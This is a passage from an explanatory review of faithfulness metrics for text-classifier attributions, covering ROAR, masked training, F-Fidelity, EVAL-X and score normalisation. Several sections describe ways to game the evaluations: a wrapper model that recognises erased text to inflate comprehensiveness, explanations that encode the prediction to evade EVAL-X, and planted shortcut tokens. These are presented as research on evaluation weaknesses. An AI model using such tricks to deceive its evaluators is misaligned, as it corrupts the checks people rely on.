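An older remedy trains a new model for each level of damage. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it for images under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In a version for text, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every text in the training and test sets.
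2. Mask the top-scored 10% of tokens in all of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training set and measure its accuracy on the masked test set.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and do the same with randomly chosen tokens.

The new classifier has seen masked text throughout its training, so its unfamiliarity with such text should no longer explain a loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than with random masking, the attribution has identified tokens that carry information about the label. If it does not, the attribution may be bad, or the text may be redundant. In the earlier review, for example, a new classifier could still learn from "delightful" when "charming" was masked.

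Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to remove this ambiguity. After masking the first 10% of tokens and retraining, they compute new attributions from the new model and use these to choose the next 10%. Their example is a review that says the movie is great and the writer really liked it. The original procedure might mask "great" and then "movie", leaving "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. Once "great" is masked, a retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful attribution should now rank that word first.

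They tested Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attribution after each removal, on an artificial problem from the original ROAR paper. Each example has 16 numbers, four of which carry the same hidden signal, and the label depends on whether the signal is positive. The ideal order removes those four numbers first. With the weights of a linear model as the attribution, Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the ideal order, while plain ROAR did worse. This confirms that recomputing handles simple duplication of a signal across inputs, although a linear model with 16 inputs is much simpler than RoBERTa.

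To summarise a whole curve in one number, Madsen and colleagues use the relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = ∫₀¹ [b(r) − p(r)] dr / ∫₀¹ [b(r) − b(1)] dr.

Here r is the share of tokens masked, p(r) is the model's performance when those tokens are chosen using the attribution, and b(r) is its performance when they are chosen at random. The denominator is the score of a hypothetical attribution that removes all the information at once, so the intended maximum is 100%. A score of zero means the attribution is no better than random.

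Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 at 0%, 50% and 100%, and masking by an attribution gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. With straight lines between the points, the area between the two curves is 0.10 and the largest possible area is 0.25, so RACU is 40%. Subtracting b(1), the accuracy at 100% masking, matters for tasks with two texts. On SNLI, RoBERTa still scored 71% with the first sentence entirely masked, because the second sentence is often enough to predict the label.

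The table shows RACU in per cent for RoBERTa and for an LSTM with an attention layer. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. Anemia and Diabetes consist of hospital records, and bAbI consists of artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts to answer.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: gradient times input | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: gradient times input | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
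|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
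| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients is the best of the three methods for RoBERTa on SNLI and the worst of the four for the LSTM on the same data, which illustrates the dependence on model and task mentioned earlier. Some of the figures are very uncertain, even though they are averages over five training runs. For example, the 95% interval for the −27.9 in the last row runs from about −77 to −10.

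Recomputing made a clear difference on the hospital records, which are highly repetitive. For both models, Recursive ROAR showed that the gradient was better than chance on Diabetes, while plain ROAR did not. Steps of 10% are still coarse, however, because many of the tokens masked in a large group duplicate one another. In the stories with three facts, masking 10% of the tokens (about 30) by their gradients left RoBERTa with an accuracy of 65%. Masking ten tokens, with new attributions after each one, reduced it to 30%.

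### Labels that leak through the masks

Retraining creates a problem that ordinary erasure avoids, because the new classifier can learn to predict the label from which words are masked. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the word "and". Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and an attribution ranks it highly there but not in negative reviews. After masking, "and" appears only in negative reviews. The new classifier can then recognise many of them from that word alone, so its accuracy rises even though the texts contain fewer words.

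They saw such a rise for RoBERTa at 60% masking on the stories with three facts, so leakage may partly explain the negative scores. They argue that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. It could still change a ranking of methods if some leak more than others, and a method that tracks the label closely has more to leak.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another fault, a persistent bias connected with how blurry an attribution map is. The bias affects both ROAR and ROAD, a later metric designed to avoid the leakage. Text has no exact equivalent of a blurry image map, but the closest would be an attribution that gives neighbouring words similar scores.

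### A retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the model whose predictions the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image attributions, says ROAR indicates how well a method identifies a dataset's key features, unlike metrics that measure one particular model. Madsen and colleagues accept a version of this objection, writing that Recursive ROAR evaluates a type of model rather than a single trained instance.

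The classifier that ROAR retrains after removing words can rely on very different words from the original. For example, the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied partly on header words such as "Posting", so an attribution that ranks these words first is faithful. But a classifier retrained without them can learn to use the religious content of the posts. If its accuracy stays high, ROAR gives the faithful attribution a poor score.

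A ranking could also do well on ROAR without using the original model at all. For example, one could rank words only by how strongly they correlate with the labels. The top words would be informative, so masking them would hurt a new classifier. Recursive ROAR has the same weakness, since one could recompute the correlations after every round. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that an attribution finds informative words than that the original model used them.

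Retraining also takes a lot of computation. With nine masking levels from 10% to 90% and five training runs at each, every attribution method requires 45 trained models per dataset, and the random baseline requires 45 more. Because Recursive ROAR also recomputes the attributions, Madsen and colleagues consider it impractical for slow attribution methods such as SHAP. They also expect it to be difficult for large language models.

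### One model that accepts masked text

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues drop retraining. They train a single model that can handle any amount of masking and use it for both predictions and the test, which avoids the objection that the test scores a different model. The approach resembles that of Hase and colleagues but covers every masking level. They leave half of each training batch unmasked and mask each text in the other half at its own random rate between 0% and 100%. The masks do not depend on the labels, so they leak no information about them.

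RoBERTa's pretraining on general text masked only about 15% of tokens, and fine-tuning for classification may erase what the model learned about masks. The new training corrects both problems. Madsen and colleagues applied it to two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and ran three checks.

They first measured accuracy on intact texts. On average it did not fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger model failed to learn the harder bAbI tasks. Training on masked text alone was much less reliable.

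Next they masked every word in each text. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model that handles masks properly should do about as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse, a clear sign that the masks distorted their predictions. The models trained on masked text reached the expected level.

The third check was a statistical test called MaSF. It records the values that the model's internal representations usually take on randomly masked validation texts. For a new text, it calculates how unusual each value is and combines the results into one p-value. A low p-value indicates that the text is unlike the masked validation texts. Madsen and colleagues ran the test on texts masked according to each attribution method, so it addresses the difference between random and selective masking, which Hase and colleagues did not resolve.

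Masked texts consistently passed the test only in models trained on masked text. On BoolQ, the ordinary model also did reasonably well, perhaps because the small training set gave it little chance to forget the mask token. A few datasets failed at 100% masking, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of fully masked texts in the validation data. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which does not prove that an input is familiar to the model. Still, this study has the most direct evidence, of those covered here, that its altered texts were familiar to the model.

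Scores were higher than with Recursive ROAR. On SST-2, RACU rose from 26.1% to 40.4% for the gradient and from 32.9% to 45.3% for Integrated Gradients. On the bAbI stories with two facts, it rose from 42.0% to 98.3% for Integrated Gradients. Madsen and colleagues present this as an improvement in faithfulness but admit that the comparison is imperfect. The higher scores are little evidence of which metric is better, because a metric can give higher scores without being more accurate. The models also differ, and leakage affects the older scores.

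RACU can exceed 100%, so it can't be read as a percentage here. Beam search scored 187% on SST-2. The formula assumes that performance is lowest at 100% masking. This assumption can fail when an attribution separates words for and against the predicted class, because masking can then remove all the supporting words and leave the opposing ones, which makes the model confidently predict the wrong class. Madsen and colleagues therefore also report the area without the division.

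They did not score the attributions on ordinary models because they considered such scores invalid. Their results therefore don't show how much the strangeness of masked text distorts scores on ordinary models.

### F-Fidelity and the evidence for text

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of an existing model on inputs that lack up to 10% of their tokens, chosen at random. To test an attribution, they remove a random half of its top-scored tokens. They cap the removal at 10% of the whole input, so the altered text never lacks a larger share of its tokens than the fine-tuning inputs did. For a text of 100 tokens, they would remove five of the top ten, or ten of the top fifty. They repeat the removal 50 times and average the drop in accuracy. A second version does the same with the low-scored tokens.

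Their test of the metric, which adds known amounts of noise to an attribution, gave its clearest results on images. With one attribution method on the CIFAR-100 dataset, ordinary removal and ROAR both ranked the noisier versions above the cleaner ones. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 the reverse, removal scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99, and F-Fidelity 0.60.

The text experiments gave quite different results. Zheng and colleagues started from Integrated Gradients attributions on SST-2 and BoolQ and made six versions, ranging from no added noise to pure noise. With an LSTM on SST-2, ordinary removal and F-Fidelity both ranked the versions in the correct order. With a small transformer, the same type of network as BERT, ordinary removal had a rank correlation of 0.94, which means it swapped one neighbouring pair. On BoolQ, all the metrics ranked the versions essentially perfectly. The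 published tables give one BoolQ result the opposite sign, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the other correlations rule it out. Zheng and colleagues did not test ROAR on text.

They attribute the difference to robustness. Removing a random 10% of the input lowered the accuracy of an image model from 73% to 42%. On SST-2, it lowered the LSTM's accuracy only from 82% to 80% and the transformer's from 81% to 73%. They therefore recommend the simpler metrics for many text tasks.

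This is the best evidence that strange inputs do not ruin erasure metrics for text, but the test was too easy to be conclusive. Every metric scored close to 1, so the test cannot show which is better. Each version had a fifth more noise than the last, and results were averaged over hundreds of texts, so a metric could pass and still be badly wrong about two methods of similar quality. The robustness check also stops at 10% removal, while sufficiency removes at least half of a text. Hase and colleagues removed up to 80%, and there the choice of replacement and the type of training made differences of many points.

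The experiments suggest that the strangeness of texts with missing words rarely hides a large difference in quality between two attributions, but it can change the size of a score and sometimes the order of methods with similar scores. The soft metrics of Zhao and Aletras, which partly erase embeddings instead of removing words, have the same problem, because classifiers don't normally receive partly erased embeddings either.

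### Choosing between the repairs

The repairs differ most in how much training they need and in which model they score.

| Approach | Extra training | Model that gets the score | Works for a single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary erasure | None | The original | Yes |
| Training on altered text (Hase and colleagues) | One training run with doubled batches | The model in use, if its developers trained it this way | Yes |
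| ROAR | New models for every method and masking level | A series of new models | No |
| Recursive ROAR | The same, with new attributions at every level | A series of new models | No |
| Training at all masking levels (Madsen and colleagues) | One run with about twice as many passes | The model in use, if its developers trained it this way | Yes |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy, shared by all methods | The copy | Yes |

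For a classifier that has not been trained yet, training at all masking levels is the most attractive option. It lowers accuracy only slightly and makes later tests fast. On one graphics processor, scoring one set of attributions for all 16 datasets with the smaller RoBERTa took 38 minutes. Computing the attributions can take much longer, and leave-one-out took 25 hours for the IMDB reviews alone. However, a team has to plan for explanations before it trains the model.

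For a classifier already in use, all of the repairs have the drawback that they test a modified copy instead of the original. F-Fidelity comes closest to testing the original, since light fine-tuning should change little of the model's behaviour, but Zheng and colleagues found on images that heavier masking during fine-tuning reduced the copy's agreement with the original. Anyone who uses F-Fidelity should therefore measure that agreement first. The alternative is to use ordinary erasure with the mask token or the attention change, include a random baseline, and treat small differences with some caution.

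Methods that mask words, such as leave-one-out and beam search, did best on the models that Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text. They expected this, because such training makes the methods' own measurements more reliable. But these methods still resemble the metric, and the training doesn't guarantee that a model responds to masked text as it would to ordinary text with less information. Whoever trains the model decides how it responds to masks, and could choose a response that produces whatever faithfulness score they want.

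## Experiments that change the score but not the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built models that respond to erased text in a way that raises their scores. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. On ordinary texts, the models' predictions and attributions stayed the same, but their comprehensiveness scores rose steeply. Later work found large differences in score even between models that nobody had tampered with, which is a problem for anyone who uses these scores to decide which of two models is easier to explain.

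### A model that recognises erased text

Texts with missing words are easy to tell from intact ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a second classifier, which they call a case detector, to do so. For a task with two labels it separates five cases: an intact text and, for each label, either the top tokens alone or a text without its top tokens. A wrapper around the original model then acts on the result:

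1. For an intact text, it returns the original model's probabilities.
2. For top tokens alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the label they support.
3. For a text without its top tokens, it returns 0 for that label and 1 for another.

In one example, a model gives a short review a 0.7 probability of being positive. Removing the top tokens lowers this to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. A wrapper around the model replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value when the original probability is 0.7.

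Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals p(top tokens alone) − p(text without them), so it can't exceed 1. The wrapper reaches 1 on every text if the detector is perfect.

Hsia and colleagues tried this with BERT on five of the ERASER datasets. They took the top 10% of tokens as the explanation and trained a new detector for each attribution method. The table shows scores before and after wrapping for the film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps the usual sign, so lower sufficiency is better.

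| Attribution | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

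Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 on the film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on the film reviews because the original model already gave the predicted class an average probability of 85.8% from the top tokens alone. It gave 77.7% without those tokens, which left plenty of room to inflate comprehensiveness. The scores fall short of the limit mainly because the detectors make mistakes. On the film reviews, they identified 85.0% to 93.7% of cases correctly.

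With the wrapper, randomly chosen tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 on the film reviews, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. The published figures for random tokens are identical on both datasets, so one set may have been copied by mistake, but the other three methods show the same effect.

Attention weights stay the same because they come from the intact text, which the wrapper passes straight to the original model. LIME's attributions could change, because LIME needs predictions for texts with words missing and the detector could react to some of those. They are certain to stay the same only if the software computes them from the original model inside the wrapper.

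The inflated scores could be considered correct, because the wrapped model's output does collapse when the top tokens are missing. If faithfulness concerns only a model's behaviour, as Shanklin and colleagues define it, the attribution describes the wrapped model better than it described the original. But random tokens then become a good explanation of a film-review classifier merely because someone trained a detector to react to their absence. This reaction never affects an ordinary review, provided the detector recognises it as intact, so knowing about it doesn't help a user understand how the model classified that review.

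Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks. In their view, working to raise the score on a good benchmark brings real progress, as it did in image recognition, and doing so within the rules should not count as cheating. This is a strong argument against using the two metrics in contests where people submit a model together with its explanations. It is weaker where the organisers fix the model and contestants submit only attributions. Contestants could still search for the best-scoring attribution, but they could not change how the model treats erased text.

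### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the prediction

Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a metric for two-part classifiers like the one Ju and colleagues built. In these classifiers, a selector picks a few tokens as the explanation, and a predictor sees only those tokens. If the two parts are trained together, the selector can classify the text itself and encode the class in its choice of tokens, for instance by selecting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The predictor learns this code and is highly accurate, even though the explanation contains no evidence for the class. Researchers call this encoding the prediction.

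Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. L2X, an existing method, selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. ROAR can't detect such a code, because its retrained classifier can learn the code too.

Their remedy was to train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, as follows:

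1. Take the training examples with their correct labels.
2. Hide each feature (a pixel or a token) with probability one half, independently of everything else.
3. Train the evaluator to predict the label from what remains.
4. Give it only the selected features of each test example and measure its accuracy.

Because features are hidden at random during training, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which ones are hidden. If its accuracy is far below the original predictor's, the selector was probably encoding the label in its choice of features. For the single pixels selected by L2X, accuracy fell from 96.0% with the original predictor to 11.4% with the evaluator, about chance for ten digits. For REAL-X, a selection method that Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding, it fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

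EVAL-X was less sensitive to a second fault, the omission of a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues generated artificial data in which one feature determined which of two groups of other features the label depended on. On one of these datasets, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature and L2X selected it 24.3% of the time. EVAL-X's accuracy was nearly the same for both, at 68.6% for REAL-X and 68.4% for L2X. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) differed slightly more, at 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.742 for L2X.

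Hsia and colleagues found two ways to encode the prediction in an explanation without EVAL-X detecting it. They counted an encoding as detected if the evaluator's performance was more than 10% below the original model's. The first method uses only the predicted label and word counts from the training data. If the model predicts "positive", the explanation consists of the words in the review most typical of positive reviews. On film reviews, where the model was 92.5% accurate, the evaluator reached 83.7% with ten such words and 92.4% with a hundred. With a single word it reached only 61.5%, so EVAL-X detected the encoding in that case.

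The second way uses the evaluator. Someone with access to it can test each word of a review and select one that makes the evaluator output the predicted label. One word per review is then enough to match the original accuracy exactly. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators and took a majority vote. Explanations of 50 tokens or more chosen this way went undetected on both measures.

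The first attack undermines EVAL-X less than the second, which can select a word solely because of a quirk in the evaluator. EVAL-X measures how well the selected words predict the correct label, and words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so the first attack's high score is correct. But that score doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the method would highlight the same words for any model that predicted "positive".

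*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* defines encoding mathematically and proves that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. EVAL-X does give its best possible score to a non-encoding explanation, but this guarantee is of limited use in practice because most explanations being compared don't reach that score.

### Similar classifiers with different scores

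The wrapper shows what a determined developer could do. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, used publicly available BERT and RoBERTa classifiers to investigate whether ordinary training also produces models that differ in their response to erased text.

Their metric, fidelity, is 1 minus the average score on the fraction test, so higher is better, and a text whose prediction never changes contributes zero. They replace tokens with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting them. All attributions came from Integrated Gradients. The four datasets are SST-2, a set of tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless, one from Wikipedia and one called Civil Comments.

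| Dataset | F1: BERT | F1: RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | Fidelity: RoBERTa | Never flips: BERT | Never flips: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.491 | 0.455 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.304 | 0.118 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate tweets | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

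The two models classify the Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two columns show why. RoBERTa kept its prediction on 86% of the comments however many tokens were masked, and each of those comments contributes zero to its score. If the two measurements cover the same comments, the other 14% flipped after an average of about 16% of their tokens were masked. For BERT, the figure was about 67%. So among the comments that flipped, Integrated Gradients found the decisive words much sooner for RoBERTa than for BERT, even though RoBERTa got the lower score.

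About 91% of the comments in the dataset's validation set are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. It is therefore reasonable that RoBERTa's predictions did not flip. BERT's predictions flipped on 91% of the comments, so it probably labelled most harmless comments as toxic once enough words were missing. This apparent fault raised BERT's score.

A phrase from SST-2 shows that whether the predicted class flips can depend little on the attribution. The sentiment model classified "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with near certainty. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, lowered the probability to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. The class never changed, so the attribution got the worst possible score even though its top three words had the largest effect.

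In a revised version of *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. They compare masking to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small change to a text to cause a wrong prediction. In one example, the classifier switched a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela from world news to business news both when an attacker replaced "vote" with "election" and when the metric masked "vote". A model that resists such changes is more robust, but it gets a lower fidelity score.

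Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work by Zafar and colleagues in which models of the same design had very different fidelity scores when only their random starting values differed. In an extended version of their paper, Crothers and colleagues add two pairs of language models, each with a standard model and a version adjusted for fairness. Classifiers built on FairBERTa consistently scored lower than those built on RoBERTa, although they classified about equally well. Classifiers built on BERT-CDA, however, tended to score higher than those built on BERT. Fairness training therefore has no uniform effect on the scores, and the researchers suspect that the starting values matter more.

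### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a model more robust by adding successful attacks to its training data with their correct labels. Yoo and Qi reported in 2021 that this raised faithfulness scores. They also suggested, based on RoBERTa's lower scores, that it might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They used four attacks that swap words or alter characters, and trained 32 models, one for each combination of attack, dataset and model type.

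They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect, but their figures for unaltered texts show a pattern by dataset. On the two toxicity datasets, fidelity rose in all 16 cases, sometimes sharply. For example, RoBERTa's score on Civil Comments rose from 0.050 to between 0.603 and 0.869, depending on the attack. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, fidelity rose in 7 of 16 cases, and no change exceeded 0.04.

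Training on damaged comments may have changed which class the models predict for a text full of unknown words. When that class changes from harmless to toxic, predictions for harmless comments can flip where they never could before. This explanation is more likely than Integrated Gradients becoming many times more faithful on one dataset and no more faithful on another, but the experiment did not test it directly.

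Fidelity was also higher on texts that an attacker had altered than on ordinary ones in 29 of 32 comparisons made before any adversarial training. A successful attack usually depends on a few altered words, so Integrated Gradients ranks those words highly and masking them soon restores the original prediction. Crothers and colleagues suggest using the metric to study such attacks, where sensitivity to masking is itself of interest.

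### The range of attainable scores

Scores can differ between models even if both respond sensibly to erased text and the attributions are perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each take four inputs. When all four are present, the first model sums 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second sums 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so both output 1. The true contributions are known exactly for both.

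Removing the inputs of the first model in order of importance gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The attributions are equally correct, but the second model gets a better score because it relies mostly on one input. The decision-flip metrics probably have the same bias, since a model that relies on few words changes its prediction after fewer removals.

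Edin and colleagues therefore look for the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for a given model and text. They average the drop over every step of removal, and they compute sufficiency by removing the least important tokens first. With these definitions the two metrics share one range. Its upper end is the best possible comprehensiveness, and its lower end is the best possible sufficiency. For the linear models the ranges are 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.35 to 0.90. The normalised score is

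(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

which gives the correct attribution a comprehensiveness of 1 for both models. (One formula in the paper has the highest score in the numerator, but the published algorithm uses the lowest, as here.)

Suppose an attribution method scores 0.40 on model A, where scores can range from 0.10 to 0.50, and 0.50 on model B, where they can range from 0.20 to 0.90. The raw score is higher on model B. The normalised scores are 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for A and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for B, so the method comes much closer to the best possible ranking on model A.

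Comparing each raw score with that of random rankings would not have the same effect. Random rankings score 0.625 on average for both linear models. The correct attribution scores 0.125 higher than this on the first model and 0.275 higher on the second, although the two margins should be equal. A random baseline indicates roughly what a useless attribution would score, but the best attainable score also varies between models.

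There are two ways to find the range. The exact way is to score every possible ranking, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 words. Twelve words have about 479 million rankings, but the drop at each step depends only on which words are missing, so the model needs to process at most 4,096 different texts. The number of texts doubles with every extra word and exceeds a billion for a 30-word sentence.

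For longer texts, they run the kind of beam search that Zhou and Shah applied to the same metrics, once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest. To choose how many partial rankings to keep, they start with one and double the number until the highest and lowest scores stop changing. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but the AG News models needed a thousand, perhaps because some words there have an effect only when several of them are removed together.

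With five partial rankings, a text of 100 tokens takes up to 50,000 forward passes, compared with five for ordinary comprehensiveness in ERASER's form. This took about a minute with BERT on a fast GPU, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The range does not depend on the attribution, so researchers can compute it once per model and text and reuse it for every attribution method.

Beam search may miss the best or worst ranking, so it can underestimate the upper limit or overestimate the lower one, but never the reverse. The range it finds can therefore be narrower than the true range, and an unusually good attribution could get a normalised score above 1.

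### What normalising did to the rankings

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve publicly available models based on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2. They ranked the models for each method and the methods for each model, before and after normalising. The table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalising agree, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders.

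| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.25 means normalising reversed the order of 37.5% of the pairs of models. A correlation of 0.90 means it reversed 5% of pairs. The rankings of models changed more than the rankings of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models did not change.

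Normalising can change the order of methods on a single model, even though it can't change their order on a single text, where every method's score goes through the same subtraction and division. The order can change in the average over many texts because normalising gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose method X beats method Y by 0.05 on a text where the range is 0.1 wide, and loses by 0.20 on a text where it is 0.8 wide. X loses by 0.075 on the raw average. After normalising, X wins the first text by 0.50 and loses the second by 0.25, so it leads by 0.125 on average. Neither average is obviously the right one. The raw average gives more weight to texts where removing words has a large effect, while the normalised average treats every text as an equally important test of the ranking.

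Large differences between models remained after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that break the methods' assumptions, for example that words contribute independently. The two models may also react differently to mask tokens, which normalising does not correct.

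Normalising also would not expose the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built. The wrapper sets the probability to 0 when the top tokens are missing. No other ranking could produce a larger drop at that step, so the inflated score would stay close to the top of the range.

### Comparisons between models and on one model

Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models. Many of these papers propose a new design or training procedure and present higher scores as a sign that it makes models easier to explain. Higher scores could equally mean that the new models rely on fewer words or react more strongly when words are missing.

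Hase and colleagues found that LIME's comprehensiveness fell after they trained BERT on altered text. The fall could come from a lower upper limit on comprehensiveness in the retrained models, with LIME as close to the limit as before. The same doubt applies to any comparison before and after a change to a model. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with LIME and a version of SHAP, to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Removing layers may also change the range of possible scores.

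These experiments give much less reason to doubt comparisons of several attribution methods on one ordinary model. All the methods are then scored over the same range and with the same model reactions to missing words, and Crothers and colleagues still consider the scores meaningful for this purpose. The high correlations for methods in the table above support this view, although the correlation of 0.81 on SNLI means that about one pair of methods in ten changed order. Even with a shared model, the comparison can be unfair, because the model's reaction to missing words can favour methods that themselves delete words.

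A developer could also tamper with a comparison of attribution methods on a single model. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method to recognise when the method's top 10% of tokens had been removed. A company that sold a classifier together with its own explanation method could train a detector for that method only, and the method would then probably outscore its rivals on the company's model. An outside evaluator could make this harder by removing 3% or 30% of the tokens instead, or by replacing the removed tokens with other words, since the detector might miss these changes. If the favoured method's lead then fell sharply, that would be a reason for suspicion.

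## Tests with planted shortcuts

In most of the tests described so far, nobody knew which words the model had relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They train the model on data with an added token or pattern that determines the label, check that the model relies on it, and see whether an attribution ranks the planted tokens first.

### How to plant a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough test of this kind for text. It opens with a film-review sentence on which four attribution methods disagree about the word "eastwood". The gradient norm gives it the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names would not know which method to trust.

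They planted three kinds of shortcut, using invented tokens that never occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** the token #0 or #1 fixes the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 fixes the label, but only if a further token, "contoken", is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

The two-token versions imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. For example, models trained on IMDB reviews learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" is uninformative without the words after it.

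The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a random text from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says.
2. Add enough of these texts to make the dataset 20% larger.
3. For the two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that neither token is informative alone.
4. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
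5. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.

In the last step, the model trained on mixed data should get nearly everything right, and the other model should do no better than chance. Both conditions held across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the models trained on mixed data scoring at least 99.7% and the ordinary models scoring 50%. Accuracy on the original test texts dropped by at most 0.6 points, so the models trained on mixed data had also learned the real task.

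The checks don't determine how much the other words contribute to a particular prediction. If a review full of praise also contains the token for "positive", the praise may affect the prediction too. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the shortcut contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

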